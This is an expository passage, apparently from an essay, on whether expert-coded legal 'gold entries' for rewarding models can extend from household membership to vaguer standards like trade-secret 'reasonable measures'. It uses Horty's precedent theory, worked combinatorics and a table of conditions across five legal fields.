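Some people doubt that the method can spread to most of law because of law's open texture. Where lawyers disagree about a term, there may be no single gold entry to reward. Heydari and Leowald accept that such disagreements exist but argue that courts gradually resolve them. Few doubted that selling a product is "economic" activity, but growing marijuana for personal medical use was a hard case until the US Supreme Court decided it. Lower courts must now follow that decision, so an expert could code a similar case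 with confidence.

They support the argument with a theory from the philosopher John Horty, in which a court that sets a precedent ranks the reasons on each side. Suppose a court decides that a moped is a vehicle under a rule that bans vehicles from a park, giving more weight to the danger of a fast motor than to people riding mopeds for fun. A later court must then treat an equally fast motorized scooter the same way. An ambulance introduces a reason that no court has weighed, so the next court may decide either way, and its decision extends the ranking.

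#### Testing the argument on household membership

The term "household member" suits this theory fairly well because the same few reasons come up repeatedly. Suppose there are three reasons to count a guest as a member (sleeping there most nights, sharing meals, paying rent) and three against (keeping a home elsewhere, having a fixed date for moving out, getting mail at another address). If every disputed case has at least one reason on each side, each side has 7 possible combinations of reasons, which makes 7 × 7 = 49 overall.

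If a tribunal excludes a guest who sleeps there most nights but keeps a home elsewhere, then on Horty's theory the decision settles four of the 49 combinations of reasons, namely this case and those with further reasons against membership. In a harder case, where the guest has all three reasons in their favor and the tribunal still excludes them solely because they keep a home elsewhere, the ruling settles 28.

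The share of combinations settled by precedent can also fall. Suppose the next guest looks after Ana's daughter, and the tribunal has never considered whether childcare counts in favor of membership. With a fourth reason in favor, there are 15 × 7 = 105 combinations, of which the earlier ruling still settles only 28, so the settled share falls from 57% to 27%. Precedent reduces the unsettled share only if courts decide cases faster than new considerations arise. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019), in *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, doubt that software will be able to reason by analogy about truly novel situations, since this takes broad knowledge of the world.

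Household membership supports the optimists' view, because benefits offices often see the same living arrangements and an agency can issue guidance on childcare without waiting for a court. So Ana's cousin could have a reliable gold entry under a particular program's rules.

#### Testing it on a reasonableness standard

Suppose a statute protects a trade secret only if its owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it confidential. A company that publishes its formula has no claim, and a company that took no precautions has a very weak one. In harder cases, the answer may depend on the value of the information, the cost of protecting it, the number of people who needed access, and what similar companies do. Ten considerations on each side, each either present or absent, would give over a million combinations, and many considerations are matters of degree.

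Courts can make vague terms more precise. Collenette and colleagues describe a case about whether a competitor could easily have duplicated some information. The competitor had spent over 2,000 hours on it without getting a fully working product, and the court held that the information was not readily ascertainable. A coder can use that ruling as a benchmark for a later case with 3,000 hours of failed work, but it gives little guidance for a case with only 200 hours.

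Reasonableness also changes over time. A password that would have been a sensible precaution thirty years ago may be inadequate now, even if no court has overruled the old decisions. Collenette and colleagues mention a system for predicting human rights decisions that originally reported results of 70% to 85%, but whose accuracy on new cases as they came in was about 59% overall. They see the decline as a sign that historical data fits changing law poorly. A gold entry for "reasonable measures" would need a date and periodic review.

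Both terms are also affected by lawyers' disagreement about which part of a precedent is binding. *What About the Precedent* (2021) contrasts Lord Halsbury's view that it is the judge's reasoning with Arthur Goodhart's view that it is the similarity of the facts. If a tribunal excludes Ana's cousin because he keeps a home elsewhere, then under Halsbury's view the same reasoning would exclude a grandmother who owns a house and spends winters with the family. Under Goodhart's view, her case would remain open because its facts are quite different. Two experts who know the same precedent can therefore code the grandmother differently.

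A higher court can also reverse a classification that looked settled. Heydari and Leowald mention a case about whether a dredge, a floating machine for digging underwater, was a "vessel". The court of appeals followed an earlier decision about a similar construction platform and held that it was not, but the Supreme Court held that it was. An expert who coded the dredge before the Supreme Court's ruling could have applied precedent faithfully and still recorded an entry that turned out to be wrong.

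The precedent argument is therefore persuasive for household membership but much weaker for reasonableness. For a standard like "reasonable measures", it seems better to record the measures a company took and score a model on those facts. The final judgment could be recorded separately and used in the reward only when a court has decided a very similar case.

### Conditions for transfer

Five conditions seem to matter for whether the method will work in another field, although no study has tested them.

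The encoded rules have to stay the same long enough for experts to code many cases against them, which is harder when the encoding is still a draft. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* used a version of ChatGPT to turn Article 6 of the EU's data protection law into rules, which legal experts then reviewed. The draft included the right to withdraw consent but left out the requirement that a request for consent be clear and distinguishable from other matters. It also attached a general principle to one rule, although the principle applies to all data processing. Correcting such mistakes can change which facts a coder needs to record.

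The case descriptions in SARA and Legal2Proleg are a few sentences long, while Article 6 cases often run to several pages even in summary. A longer text takes longer to code and gives experts more chances to notice different things.

A schema lets coders separate facts from conclusions if opposing lawyers could accept most of its entries. The lawyers would probably agree that the hospital sent supplies to other clinics, but not that it violated the agreement.

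An agency or court can settle a dispute over how to treat Ana's cousin. But a judge may never rule on the wording of a private contract, and the same phrase can mean something different in another agreement.

Experts need to see the same question several times before they code it consistently, and a model needs varied examples of it. The European court's database had 735 usable Article 6 cases from 2015 onward, but they covered many different complaints, so some factors rarely came up.

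The table gives a rough assessment of five possible fields:

| Field | Stable encoding | Short stories | Separable facts | Authority | Repeated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing deadlines | yes | yes | mostly | yes | yes |
| Household membership | mostly | mostly | with a careful schema | yes | yes |
| Standard contracts | for each form | mostly | with a careful schema | sometimes | yes |
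| Fair-trial complaints | mostly | no | rarely | yes | for common complaints |
| Reasonable measures | no | rarely | partly | slowly | few that are alike |

Filing deadlines look ideal for this approach. Heydari and Leowald explain the German rules, under which a one-month period triggered by an event on 31 January ends on the last day of February. In 2027 that is a Sunday, so the deadline moves to Monday, 1 March. To calculate this, a program needs only the date and type of the event, the length of the period, and the place, which determines the public holidays.

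But a clerk can copy most of those facts from a letter, and a current model probably can too, so expert coding would add little. Gold mappings tend to be less necessary where conditions make them easy to produce. Experts' time seems better used on household membership and standard contracts. Questions in these areas recur often enough for experts to settle on consistent answers, and a model can't copy those answers from the story.
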